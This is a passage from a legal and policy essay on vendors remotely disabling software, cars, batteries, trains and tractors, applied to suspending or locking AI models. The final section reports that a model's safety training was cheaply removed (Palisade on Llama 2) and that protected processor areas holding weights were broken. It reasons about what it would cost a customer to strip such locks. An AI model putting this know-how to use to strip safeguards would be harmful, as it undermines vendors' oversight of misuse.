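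Braucher reports that film studios, newspaper and magazine publishers, record companies and telecommunications companies negotiated exclusions from the Virginia law, and that insurers got a partial exclusion in Maryland. Maryland's attorney general tried to get consumers excluded too, but failed. The large industries could persuade a legislature to exempt them, so they did not need to evade a vendor's switch or fight one in court.

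In August 2000 the commissioners banned electronic self-help in mass-market transactions, which protected consumers but few medium-sized or large businesses. By November 2001 they were considering proposals to ban it altogether or require a court order first. In 2002 they replaced regulation with a general ban, largely because business customers would not accept the practice. They stopped promoting the Act in 2003.

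### Suspending a hosted AI model

A vendor that suspends a customer's account on a hosted service doesn't touch the customer's computers. UCITA called a contract for such a service an "access contract", and treated cutting off access much more leniently than disabling software on the customer's own machines. The draft that Cohen examined let the vendor cut off access after a material breach, and the final text kept this as an exception to the rules on self-help. So the requirements for separate consent and 15 days' notice, and the protection for public health, apparently did not apply. This exception made some sense when hosted services were mostly databases that people consulted, but it makes less sense for an AI model that a hospital or a bank has built into its daily work.

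AI companies, and the cloud companies that host their models, have kept broad powers to suspend customers. OpenAI promises written notice before it withdraws zero data retention, which is closer to the notice required by section 816, but the withdrawal changes how customers are monitored and doesn't stop the service. Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's notice before cutting most of its direct access to Anthropic's models, though nobody had accused Windsurf of breaking a rule. Section 816 would have given 15 days' notice even to a customer that had broken its licence.

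A notice period works well for debts, because a vendor that waits two weeks loses at most two weeks' fees. But when a customer is using the software in a forbidden way, waiting lets the harm to other people continue. Unit 8200 reportedly moved its archive out of Microsoft's data centres within days, so 15 days' warning would have given it enough time to do this. Immediate suspension is easy to justify when a cyberattack is in progress. A vendor that suspects misuse by one department of a large agency could suspend that department's accounts at once and give notice before suspending the others.

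If a vendor suspends a customer by mistake, the contract usually limits what the vendor has to pay. According to McDonald, software vendors' agreements typically exclude liability for consequential losses and cap liability for direct losses at the licence fee. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company pays $2 million a year for a hosted model and a mistaken suspension costs it $20 million in lost business, the value of Revlon's delayed deliveries. Under these terms it would recover at most $2 million, and perhaps nothing, because nearly all of its loss is consequential. A vendor with this protection has little financial reason to investigate carefully before suspending a customer.

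Large customers can negotiate better terms, and governments can go further. Israel reportedly got Google and Amazon to give up any right to suspend it, and the US General Services Administration's new clause overrides any vendor policy that conflicts with it. Customers too small to change the contract are therefore most at risk of a careless suspension.

### Disabling a copy on the customer's machines

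The law is much stricter when the vendor has to reach into a computer that belongs to someone else. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American statute on computer misuse, punishes certain kinds of access without authorisation and access that exceeds it. Gitter thought a customer in Revlon's position could use the rule against exceeding authorisation, because it had let the supplier in to develop software, not to disable it. That argument has been weaker since 2021, when the Supreme Court ruled that a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a system that are off limits, not by using permitted access for a bad purpose. The case concerned a police officer who had searched a licence-plate database in return for money.

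Vendors face more risk from another part of the statute, which makes it a crime to knowingly send a program or command to a computer and thereby intentionally cause damage without authorisation. "Damage" includes making data or a system unavailable, so a shutdown command closely fits the description unless the customer has authorised it. Whether the vendor is enforcing its rights or committing an offence may depend on having a clear clause in the contract, which ADP more or less had. Professional Systems' disk would be very hard to defend under this rule today.

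An AI vendor could give a model on a customer's own servers an expiry date, so that it stops without a command from the vendor. Section 605 of the Act allowed software to stop at the end of a stated period without further notice. An expiry date requires no connection to the machine, so it could work even in an isolated deployment, where Anthropic has no other way of stopping Claude. The customer would know the date in advance, and the vendor could decline to issue a new key if it learned of a breach.

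A defence ministry would probably refuse such a term, since the date might fall in the middle of a war. It could ask for a key that lasts ten years, which would make the limit nearly useless, or for a spare key held by someone the vendor doesn't control. It also has its own engineers. Clayton, a small company, got past its vendor's lock with the help of one former employee, and an army that physically held the machines could do at least as well.

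### Declining to renew

A vendor's legally safest course is to let the contract expire. UCITA distinguished "cancellation", which ends a contract because the other side broke it, from "termination", which ends it for any other permitted reason. A vendor that declines to renew doesn't have to prove a breach, reveal how it learned of one or persuade a judge that its reading of the usage policy is right. It also avoids most of the risk of damages, as long as it keeps serving the customer until the last day and hasn't promised a renewal.

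If a vendor declines to renew a contract for a hosted model, the service stops when the contract ends, and the customer has had months to prepare. But a customer with two years left on its contract can continue the forbidden use for those two years.

Non-renewal has less effect on a copy that runs on the customer's own machines. The vendor stops supplying new versions, but the old one keeps working unless it has an expiry date. Hacking Team's spyware soon became useless without updates, whereas an AI model that summarises intercepted calls loses its value much more slowly. The contract can require the customer to delete the model when the licence ends, but the vendor cannot check whether a copy on a classified network has been deleted.

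## Lenders that disable cars and batteries

American lenders have been switching off cars since the late 1990s, mostly cars bought by people with poor credit. These borrowers lack an army's advantages, because they have no engineers, little money for lawyers and few other lenders to turn to. A breach is also very easy to detect, since the lender only has to check whether a payment has arrived. Technical enforcement should therefore work at least as well here as anywhere else.

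### How the device works

A starter-interrupt device sits under the dashboard and connects to the ignition. In early versions, the borrower got a new code after each payment and couldn't start the car without it, according to law professor Juliet Moringiello's article *Automating Repossession* (reprinted in Rubenstrunk, Gold and Velaz Rivero, *Remote Control*, 2024). Lenders now disable the car by sending a command. Many devices also report the car's location, which helps the lender repossess it.

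The device blocks only the starter, so a car that is already running should keep running. ABA Journal's *Meet the Disabler* describes a model that flashes yellow, then red, and beeps. If the borrower still doesn't pay that day, the car won't start again once the driver turns it off.

USASF, which collected payments for a chain of used-car dealers in the southeastern United States, followed a typical timetable. According to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. USASF Servicing, LLC* (2023), a complaint by the US regulator of consumer lending, a car beeped for ten seconds at every start and stop during the first four days after a missed payment. On the fifth day, USASF disabled the car unless the borrower had promised to pay. It generally didn't repossess a car until the borrower was 60 days late. Because sending a command costs almost nothing and sending a tow truck is expensive, a lender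 that can disable cars remotely can punish a late payment about eight weeks sooner.

The total number of devices in use is uncertain. The CFPB says only that many auto lenders require them. All the cars USASF handled between early 2017 and August 2021 had a device, and about 64,000 of its dealers' customers bought a particular add-on product in that period, so USASF alone must have had tens of thousands of devices.

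Lenders say the devices help borrowers too. Auto Dealer Today's *The Consumer Wins Argument for Starter Interrupt Devices* argues that lenders save on towing and storage and could pass some of the savings on as cheaper loans, though it only assumes they would. Atta-Krah (2016), in *Preventing a Boom from Turning Bust*, objects that the device does not help a lender judge whether the borrower can afford the loan; a lender that can force payment cheaply has less reason to check.

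It's hard to tell from lenders' records how much good the devices do. Suppose a borrower has $1,400 left this month and owes $1,000 in rent and $500 on the car. With a device in the car, the borrower will probably pay the car lender first and the landlord late. The lender's default rate falls, but the borrower is no better off. A fair test would compare similar borrowers with and without devices and count all their missed bills.

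### Cars disabled by mistake

USASF admitted to the CFPB that since 2016 it had wrongly disabled cars at least 7,500 times and wrongly sounded warnings more than 71,000 times. In at least 5,200 of the shut-offs, the borrower was not in default or had promised to pay. In another 1,500, USASF had told the borrower it would not disable the car. It blamed programming errors, systems that failed to communicate and human error.

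Over roughly the same period, USASF admitted to 78 wrongful repossessions. It surely disabled many more cars than it towed, so the error rates may differ less than the totals do. But a lender has to pay for a repossession and send someone to take the car, and both give it some reason to check first.

A lender that enforces debts using its own records also enforces the errors in them. USASF was often wrong about whether a borrower had missed a payment, although software customers' lawyers had once argued that car loans were the easy case for self-help because anyone could check this. It also charged borrowers twice for insurance at least 34,000 times, and some of them fell into arrears and lost their cars as a result.

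After the regulator sued, USASF filed for bankruptcy and never answered the complaint. The court found it liable in August 2024 and three months later ordered it to pay a $10 million penalty and about $32.6 million to consumers, according to CFPB's *USASF Servicing, LLC*. Because the company is bankrupt, it may never pay most of that money, which covers all five practices in the complaint, including the double billing.

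Belles reports in *Under the Hood* that the regulator's examiners found similar conduct at other lenders and criticised them for "unfairly engaging devices that interfered with driving". The Consumer Federation of America (2025) has since warned that this conduct will go unchecked if the CFPB dismantles much of its supervision of auto lending.

### Dangerous places and emergencies

The evidence of physical danger is weaker than the evidence of mistakes, and much of it consists of officials' warnings. Moringiello quotes a 1999 letter from the Iowa attorney general's office about a car that dies at a stop sign on a snowy hill and won't restart, which also puts other drivers at risk. Michigan's attorney general pointed out in 2007 that a tow truck takes the car away, whereas a lender that disables a car may leave it and its driver somewhere unsafe.

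The worst allegation, that a device shut down a car in traffic, is disputed. Auto Dealer Today's *Better Than Repossession* (2015) objects that other publications repeated one borrower's claim in The New York Times until it became a "fact". The objection is fair, given how the devices work, but a car that stalls at a junction and won't restart is nearly as dangerous as one that shuts down while moving.

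According to the Consumers Council of Missouri's *Starter Cut-off Devices Keep Car Payments Coming But Scare Consumers*, lenders try to disable cars in the middle of the night to minimize disruption. This avoids stranding people at work, but borrowers find out only when they try to leave the house. PassTime, the biggest supplier, lets borrowers restart a disabled car for 24 hours.

Critics often ask what happens to a mother who has to take a sick child to hospital at two in the morning. Auto Dealer Today answers that she can restart a disabled car with a phone call, whereas she couldn't get a towed car back until the next day. This is a good answer if the lender would otherwise have towed the car, but a USASF borrower who was five days late would still have had a working car if the lender hadn't disabled it.

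### The state rules

Most US states have no specific rules on remote disabling. Moringiello described the exceptions in 2022:

| State | What the rule covers | Notice | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | Consumer and business collateral | Separate consent from consumers, and notice before the shut-off | No shut-off if the lender has reason to know it would seriously harm the public |
| Colorado | Business equipment | No extra notice | No shut-off if immediate injury is reasonably foreseeable |
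| California | Cars from dealers that also make the loan | At signing and before the shut-off | Restart in an emergency |
| Nevada | Consumers' vehicles | Before the shut-off | No shut-off while someone is driving, and emergency use |
| New Jersey | Consumers' vehicles | At signing, then a grace period and a warning | No shut-off in motion, and 48 hours' use afterwards |
| New York | Consumer debts | In the loan agreement and before the shut-off | None |

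Connecticut copied its safety test word for word from section 816, the software rule that almost no state adopted. The test depends on what the lender has reason to know, and a lender that disables hundreds of cars a night knows very little about each driver. New Jersey's 48-hour rule protects a driver whether or not the lender knows about an emergency.

Nevada went furthest by treating a shut-off as a "constructive repossession". According to Auto Remarketing's *New Nevada law greatly impacts GPS & starter interrupt usage*, lenders therefore have to report it to a credit bureau, and the industry expected many of them to stop using the switch and keep only the tracking. The rule makes lenders think harder before disabling a car, but it could also leave a borrower who paid a week late with a repossession on their credit record. Shut-offs elsewhere leave no such record, which an industry representative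 quoted in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Late Payment?* (2018) considered "really important from the consumer's point of view".

### Who has to go to court

When someone files for bankruptcy in the United States, the law immediately stops creditors from collecting debts or controlling the debtor's property. Judges have therefore had to decide when a device that can disable a car counts as control. In a 2005 Arkansas case, a lender made a bankrupt borrower phone every month for a new code to start her car. The judge ruled that this broke the law because she should have been free to use her car without asking. Two years later, a South Carolina judge accepted a device on a bankrupt borrower's car because the lender had kept supplying the right codes.

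Both judges let the lender leave the device in place. They were concerned with whether the borrower could drive without the lender's interference. The Department of War similarly objected to having to call Anthropic for an exception to the company's rules.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied a broader version of this idea on October 26, 2022, in case XII ZR 89/21. Renault's bank leased batteries to people who had bought their electric cars separately. A clause let the bank block a battery from recharging if it ended the lease because the customer had breached it. A consumer association from Saxony sued to stop the bank from using the clause, according to Basic Tutorials' *BGH*. The bank had promised 14 days' warning, nearly twice what ADP gave Farrell.

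According to the German legal scholars Kainer and Halkenhäuser, the appeal court in Düsseldorf treated the block as interference with the customer's possession of the battery, and the Federal Court of Justice largely upheld its judgment. The bank owned the battery throughout, but German law generally protects a person who holds a thing even against its owner, who must go to court to get it back. The bank never touched the battery, but preventing it from charging made it useless to the customer.

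Noerr's *German Federal Court of Justice*, a law firm's summary, sets out the higher court's reasons for finding the clause unfair. Suppose a battery loses half its range and the customer pays less rent, as German law may allow. The bank calls this a default, ends the lease and blocks charging. If the customer was entitled to pay less, the lease is still valid, but the customer has to sue to get charging restored and goes without the car until a court decides. Without the clause, the bank would have to sue, and the customer could keep driving in the meantime.

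The court also objected that the bank's switch disabled more than the bank's property. The battery was specific to the manufacturer, so a customer couldn't realistically fit another, and blocking it made a much more valuable car useless.

The bank's worry was reasonable, since a battery wears out while a former customer keeps using it. The court held that lessors must bear this risk. They can claim compensation for the extra use or ask for a deposit at the start. But the people most likely to miss a payment are also the least able to pay a deposit. American lenders would say that without their devices, these people couldn't get a car at all.

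The ruling protects consumers but doesn't settle whether a company could agree to such a clause, so a hospital that leases equipment can't rely on its protection.

### Moringiello's limits

Moringiello would let lenders disable collateral remotely, but with limits specific to the practice. The ALI Adviser's abstract of her article, *Automating Repossession*, says remote disabling "should be a permissible creditor remedy" under the Uniform Commercial Code. She thinks the current code permits it for business equipment but not for consumer goods.

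She argues that the code's existing limit, the ban on breaching the peace, doesn't fit, since nobody fights a radio signal. In her article, she identifies what the law should protect instead:

- **Safety.** A creditor should not disable something if that would endanger the debtor or the public.
- **A chance to object.** Many courts make a repossessor stop if the owner protests in person. A borrower can't protest to a device, so the creditor should give notice first.
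- **Other property and privacy.** A shut-off can destroy data or close a business. It can also reach into a locked garage or a kitchen, where a repossessor may not go without permission.

She points to satellite finance as a useful model, though she doesn't draft a finished rule. Lenders can't physically repossess a satellite in orbit, so they want the codes that control it. The Space Protocol, a 2012 addition to a treaty on financing mobile equipment, lets a country or a public service provider register that a satellite supports a public service such as air navigation. After that, a lender may not use its remedies in a way that stops the service.

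### Limits for an AI service that people depend on

Advance registration seems the most valuable of these limits for an AI model that a hospital uses to check drug doses. The vendor can't tell from the prompts which patients would be in danger if the model stopped, but the hospital knows before it signs the contract. It could name the functions that must keep running, and the vendor could suspend everything else. Colorado's lawmakers may have had hospitals in mind, since commentary on their rule mentions software in critical care equipment.

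It would also make sense to let the hospital restore a suspended service for 48 hours in an emergency, without first persuading the vendor's support staff. The vendor could review the use afterwards. USASF's record is a good reason to insist on this, because a mistaken suspension is most dangerous when only the company that imposed it can lift it.

The ban on disabling a moving car suggests a similar rule for AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. An agent that stops halfway through updating medication records could leave them worse than before. The vendor should normally refuse new tasks and let the agent finish its current one or return to a safe point.

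The German court's approach works better for disputes over money, where the vendor can wait for a judge and claim interest, than for misuse, where the harm can continue during the wait. Notice periods have the same problem. If someone runs a cyberattack from the hospital's account, the vendor should be able to stop that task at once, even if it must leave the dose checks running.

Powerful customers could also abuse these protections. An army could register its whole intelligence system as essential to safety, or use a 48-hour restart to finish the operation the vendor objected to. Registration should therefore be limited to narrow functions, such as medical evacuation or air defence, and someone other than the customer should approve it.

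## Software locks in tractors and trains

Farmers and railway workshops are better able than car borrowers to fight a software lock. They have physical access to the machine, they lose money every day it stands idle, and some can afford to hire people who understand software. A Polish workshop hired such people in 2022, after trains it had serviced would not start.

### Newag's trains

The Polish manufacturer Newag builds electric trains called Impuls. Koleje Dolnośląskie, the regional railway of Lower Silesia, hired an independent workshop, SPS, to overhaul some of them, which put SPS in competition with Newag's service business. Four of the trains failed after SPS worked on them, according to Railway Supply's *Hacker scandal involving Newag trains*.

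When SPS tried to tow one of the stranded Impuls trains out of the way with a working one, the working train stopped too. Another Impuls stopped in a similar way at a workshop in Szczecin. RailTarget reported that more than half of the trains were now out of service, so the railway had to change its timetable and find replacements, and SPS faced a penalty of several thousand zlotys a day. Newag said that a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but no such system appeared in the 20,000 pages of documentation.

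SPS, not the railway, then hired Dragon Sector, a team of Polish security researchers known for hacking competitions. They extracted the software from the trains' computers, compared trains that ran with trains that didn't, and had the dead ones working by late summer. In December 2023 they publicly described several conditions that could stop a train, which varied from one train to another:

- The train had stood still for a long time, about ten days in one version.
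- Its GPS position was inside the grounds of certain workshops, most of them run by Newag's competitors.
- Somebody had replaced a component with one that had a different serial number.
- A certain date had passed.

The date check, which made the train report a working compressor as broken from November 21, 2021, contained a mistake. It tested the day, month and year separately, so the false fault could appear only in the last days of November and December.

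Some of these conditions might have an innocent purpose. A manufacturer could want a mechanic to inspect a train that has stood unused, and checking serial numbers can catch counterfeit parts. A list of competitors' workshops is much harder to explain as a safety measure.

Newag denied putting any such locks in its trains and called the accusations baseless. In 2024 it sued in Warsaw, accusing SPS and the researchers of defamation and "gross copyright infringement" (Krechetov and Savenkova, *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*, 2024). It put the harm to its reputation at €1.37 million (Railway Supply, *IT Scandal Surrounding Newag Trains*, 2024).

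The copyright case opened on August 28, 2024. Woźniak reported in *Newag admits* that the company conceded Dragon Sector had not modified the trains' software. The concession weakens Newag's argument that outsiders' interference had made the trains unsafe, and makes it hard to suggest that the researchers planted the code. By then, prosecutors in Kraków were investigating the affair and a parliamentary group had held hearings on it. The copyright claim won't settle who wrote the locks, because the researchers could have infringed copyright and still reported their findings truthfully.

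### Stolen tractors and repair software

Remote locks have a better reputation when they stop thieves. In spring 2022, Russian troops took farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine. CNN reported that some of the machines travelled about 1,100 km to Chechnya, where the thieves found they had been locked remotely. The dealer could also track the machines by GPS, but he didn't get them back. CNN's source believed that the thieves had found consultants in Russia to try to bypass the lock. Even if the consultants failed, the thieves could sell the machines for parts.

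Deere's American customers were fighting a different kind of lock. A farmer can install a new electronic part in a tractor, but the part may not work until software has paired it with the machine. According to the FTC, the US competition and consumer protection agency, Deere makes the only software that can do every such repair and used to give the full version only to its authorised dealers. So a farmer whose combine broke at harvest time had to wait for a dealer and pay the dealer's price.

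By 2017 some farmers were buying cracked copies of the dealers' software online, many from Ukraine and its neighbours. *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (Tsai, 2026) quotes The Drive as saying that farmers hacked their machines just to get them "up and running again". In August 2022 an Australian hacker known as Sick Codes showed a conference in Las Vegas that he had taken full control of the computer behind a Deere touchscreen. He had spent months working on boards he had bought himself, which Deere couldn't prevent.

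Deere had signed agreements with farmers' groups to provide repair tools. According to 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement*, the tools were often unavailable, overpriced or worse than the dealers' versions, and there was little or no way to enforce the agreements.

### The FTC's case against Deere

In January 2025 the FTC, Illinois and Minnesota sued Deere for monopolising the repair of its farm equipment, and three more states joined the next month (National Agricultural Law Center, *Deere Agrees to Settle FTC Lawsuit*). Deere called the case baseless. It also argued that it couldn't monopolise repair services because it doesn't sell them directly (Raza, 2026, *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment*). The company doesn't, but its dealers do, and a dealer is worth more to Deere if it can offer repairs that nobody else can do.

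The parties settled on July 8, 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) sets out the terms, which last ten years. Deere must offer owners and independent mechanics the same repair tools as its dealers, at a fair price that considers what they can afford. It must offer them each new tool once more than half of its US dealer locations have it. It must also tell dealers not to retaliate against farmers who do their own repairs. For a few models with another manufacturer's engine, Deere needs that company's approval before it can provide all the repair tools, and it must use its best efforts to get it.

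Under one term of the order, owners must be able to disable and reset "any electronic lock, immobilizer, or security-related function" when a repair requires it. This includes immobilisers that prevent theft, so the order lets the software check who the user is and whether that person has authority over the particular machine. Deere can therefore protect machines against theft while giving owners the tool, although a stolen password becomes more valuable as more people have one.

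The order takes legal effect only when Judge Iain Johnston signs it. The FTC's case page, *Federal Trade Commission, Plaintiff v. Deere & Company, Defendant*, still listed it as pending in late July, but Deere has agreed to comply in the meantime. By the end of 2026, Deere must let owners diagnose and reprogram machines offline. Offline access matters because a repair tool that works only while connected to Deere gives the company another way to stop the repair.

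*Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2026) argues that the FTC could have got relief for farmers sooner if it had kept negotiating in January 2025 instead of suing. That may be true, but Deere had promised access before, and a court can punish the company for contempt if it violates this order.

Farmers had brought their own antitrust case, and in April Deere agreed to settle it for $99 million with "no finding of wrongdoing" (Arnold & Porter, *John Deere's $99 Million Settlement and the Accelerating State Right-to-Repair Landscape*, 2026). The case covers more than 200,000 farmers, so they would receive less than $500 each on average, before legal fees. A Missouri farmer who had been a lead plaintiff objects that the amount is too small, and the court will hold a hearing on January 19, 2027 (Western Ag Network, *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval*,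 2026).

So far few farmers use the official tool. WIRED, also quoted by Tsai, reported that it had about a thousand daily users a year after Deere launched it, and that Deere struggled even to make customers aware of it. Farmers need such software only when something breaks, so the low daily figure doesn't prove that the tool is bad, but Deere's lawyers can't cite it as evidence of strong demand either.

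### The ban on breaking a lock

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law, makes it illegal to circumvent a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress was mainly thinking of films and music. But copyright also protects the software in a tractor, so a farmer who bypassed a lock to fix a machine risked breaking the same law as someone who copied a DVD. Deere's view of what a buyer gets is also narrower than most people's. It told the US Copyright Office in 2015 that the buyer receives "an implied license for the life of the vehicle to operate the vehicle".

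Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses from the ban on breaking software locks. Since 2015 an exemption has let owners get past locks to diagnose, repair or lawfully modify their vehicles, including tractors, and since 2018 mechanics have been able to do it for them. The exemptions don't apply to the same law's ban on making or selling tools for breaking locks. A farmer is therefore allowed to break the lock, but few farmers can write a program to do it, and a company that sells them one may be breaking the law.

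The ban restricts government customers much less. Section 1201(e) of the same law permanently exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective, information security and intelligence activity by federal and state agencies and their contractors. An intelligence agency that broke a lock on an AI model to analyse intercepted calls would have a good argument that the ban didn't apply, though the vendor might still sue for breach of contract. The vendor might also have trouble relying on the ban against private customers, because it is unclear whether copyright protects a model's weights, which are produced by training rather than written by a human.

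European law gives customers a more direct right to fix software. In *Top System*, decided in October 2021, a Belgian government recruitment office had decompiled a supplier's program, or converted it back into code a programmer can read, and disabled a function that didn't work. The EU's Court of Justice held that a lawful buyer may decompile a program to correct errors that affect how it runs. A contract can regulate how the buyer does this but can't prohibit it entirely.

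The supplier and the customer may disagree about what counts as an error. If the documentation describes a limit, the software is working as the seller promised, and a customer who removes the limit isn't correcting an error. If a train stops because of a condition that appears nowhere in 20,000 pages of documentation, the owner can reasonably call it a fault. An AI vendor that discloses what its model will refuse would be in a better legal position in Europe than one that hides those limits.

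### Right-to-repair laws

Copyright exemptions let owners break a lock but don't require the manufacturer to help. Colorado's 2023 right-to-repair law, the first in America for farm equipment, requires manufacturers to provide parts, manuals and software, including whatever an owner needs to reset a security lock after a repair. In 2024 Oregon banned makers of consumer electronics from using software to stop an independently installed part from working. Dragon Sector reported a similar restriction in the Polish trains.

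The EU's repair directive has applied since July 31, 2026. It forbids manufacturers from using contract terms, hardware or software to obstruct the repair of listed products, unless they have a legitimate and objective reason. The list contains household goods such as washing machines and phones, so the directive would not have helped SPS. An older EU regulation covers tractors and entitles independent mechanics to repair information.

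Lawmakers wrote most of these rules because manufacturers had used locks to keep repair work for themselves. But the rules also have to cover locks built for legitimate reasons, since a legislature can't easily tell from the outside why a company built one. Manufacturers accused of protecting their profits have replied that they were protecting safety or preventing theft. Newag's unexplained "safety system" makes even honest claims of this kind harder to believe.

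The safety argument has substance. A tractor with its engine power turned up may be too fast for its brakes, and a mistake in a 15-tonne machine's steering software can kill somebody. Lawmakers have mostly responded by separating repair from modification. Colorado's law doesn't entitle owners to switch off safety warnings permanently or to break emissions rules. The Deere order likewise covers only the tools needed to restore a machine to "factory specifications".

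This distinction should reassure AI vendors somewhat. A customer with a right to repair could demand a working model, but a refusal the vendor had disclosed would be part of the specification. The more serious threat is that lawmakers prohibit limits after a vendor uses them, or seems to use them, to hurt a competitor. Lawmakers could cite Anthropic's decision to cut off Windsurf as an example.

### Locks on a customer's own machines

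An AI model on a customer's own servers is in much the same position as an Impuls train in SPS's workshop. The customer can study it indefinitely without the vendor knowing. A customer who keeps testing a limit on a vendor-hosted model may lose the account, but an engineer with the weights can experiment on a copy and make another if it breaks.

Trained refusals are easy to remove under these conditions. In 2023 Palisade Research, a non-profit, reported that it had undone the safety training of one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200, without much loss of ability. Newer training methods may resist this better, but the customer can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. It can then install the unlocked version on all its machines, much as farmers shared the cracked dealer software.

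A vendor could encrypt the weights so that they run only inside a protected area of the processor, which would also let it enforce an expiry date. But the processor has to decrypt the weights to use them, and the customer owns the processor. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security firm extracted secret keys from the protected areas of current Intel and AMD server chips. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, but they had to attach it to the server's memory. A cloud company can guard against this by keeping strangers away from its servers, but an army that runs the model on its own servers would already have the physical access it needs. Limits built into AI chips would have to survive the same kind of attack.

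Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ministry pays eight engineers $400,000 a year each and they take six months to remove a lock. The work costs $1.6 million. That is a minor expense for a ministry that spends $100 million a year on AI, and it would probably be worth paying even with only a one in five chance of success.

The six months could matter more than the money. A lock on a tractor has to last for 20 years or more, because the tractor does. By the time the engineers had unlocked an AI model, the ministry might be able to download an open-weight one that was about as good. A lock that holds for a year therefore protects most of the advantage a vendor's model has over the alternatives, but it does little to prevent surveillance that an older model can handle just as well.

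Even a customer that could break a lock may decide not to. The US armed forces have plenty of engineers, but they own many machines that they can't fully repair because the manufacturers kept the technical data and the rights to it. In April 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Army to seek the right to repair in its contracts, but in December Congress dropped repair provisions from the annual defence bill after contractors had opposed them. An army that needs spare parts, warranties and the next version of a weapon from a manufacturer has reasons to stay on good terms with it. AI vendors release new models much more often than arms manufacturers release new weapons, so a ministry that wanted the next model might choose not to break the lock on the current one.

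A lock also makes it harder to breach a limit by accident or in secret. An officer can violate a usage policy without noticing, or claim not to have noticed, but removing a lock takes a decision, a budget and several engineers, any of whom might later talk to an inspector general or a journalist.
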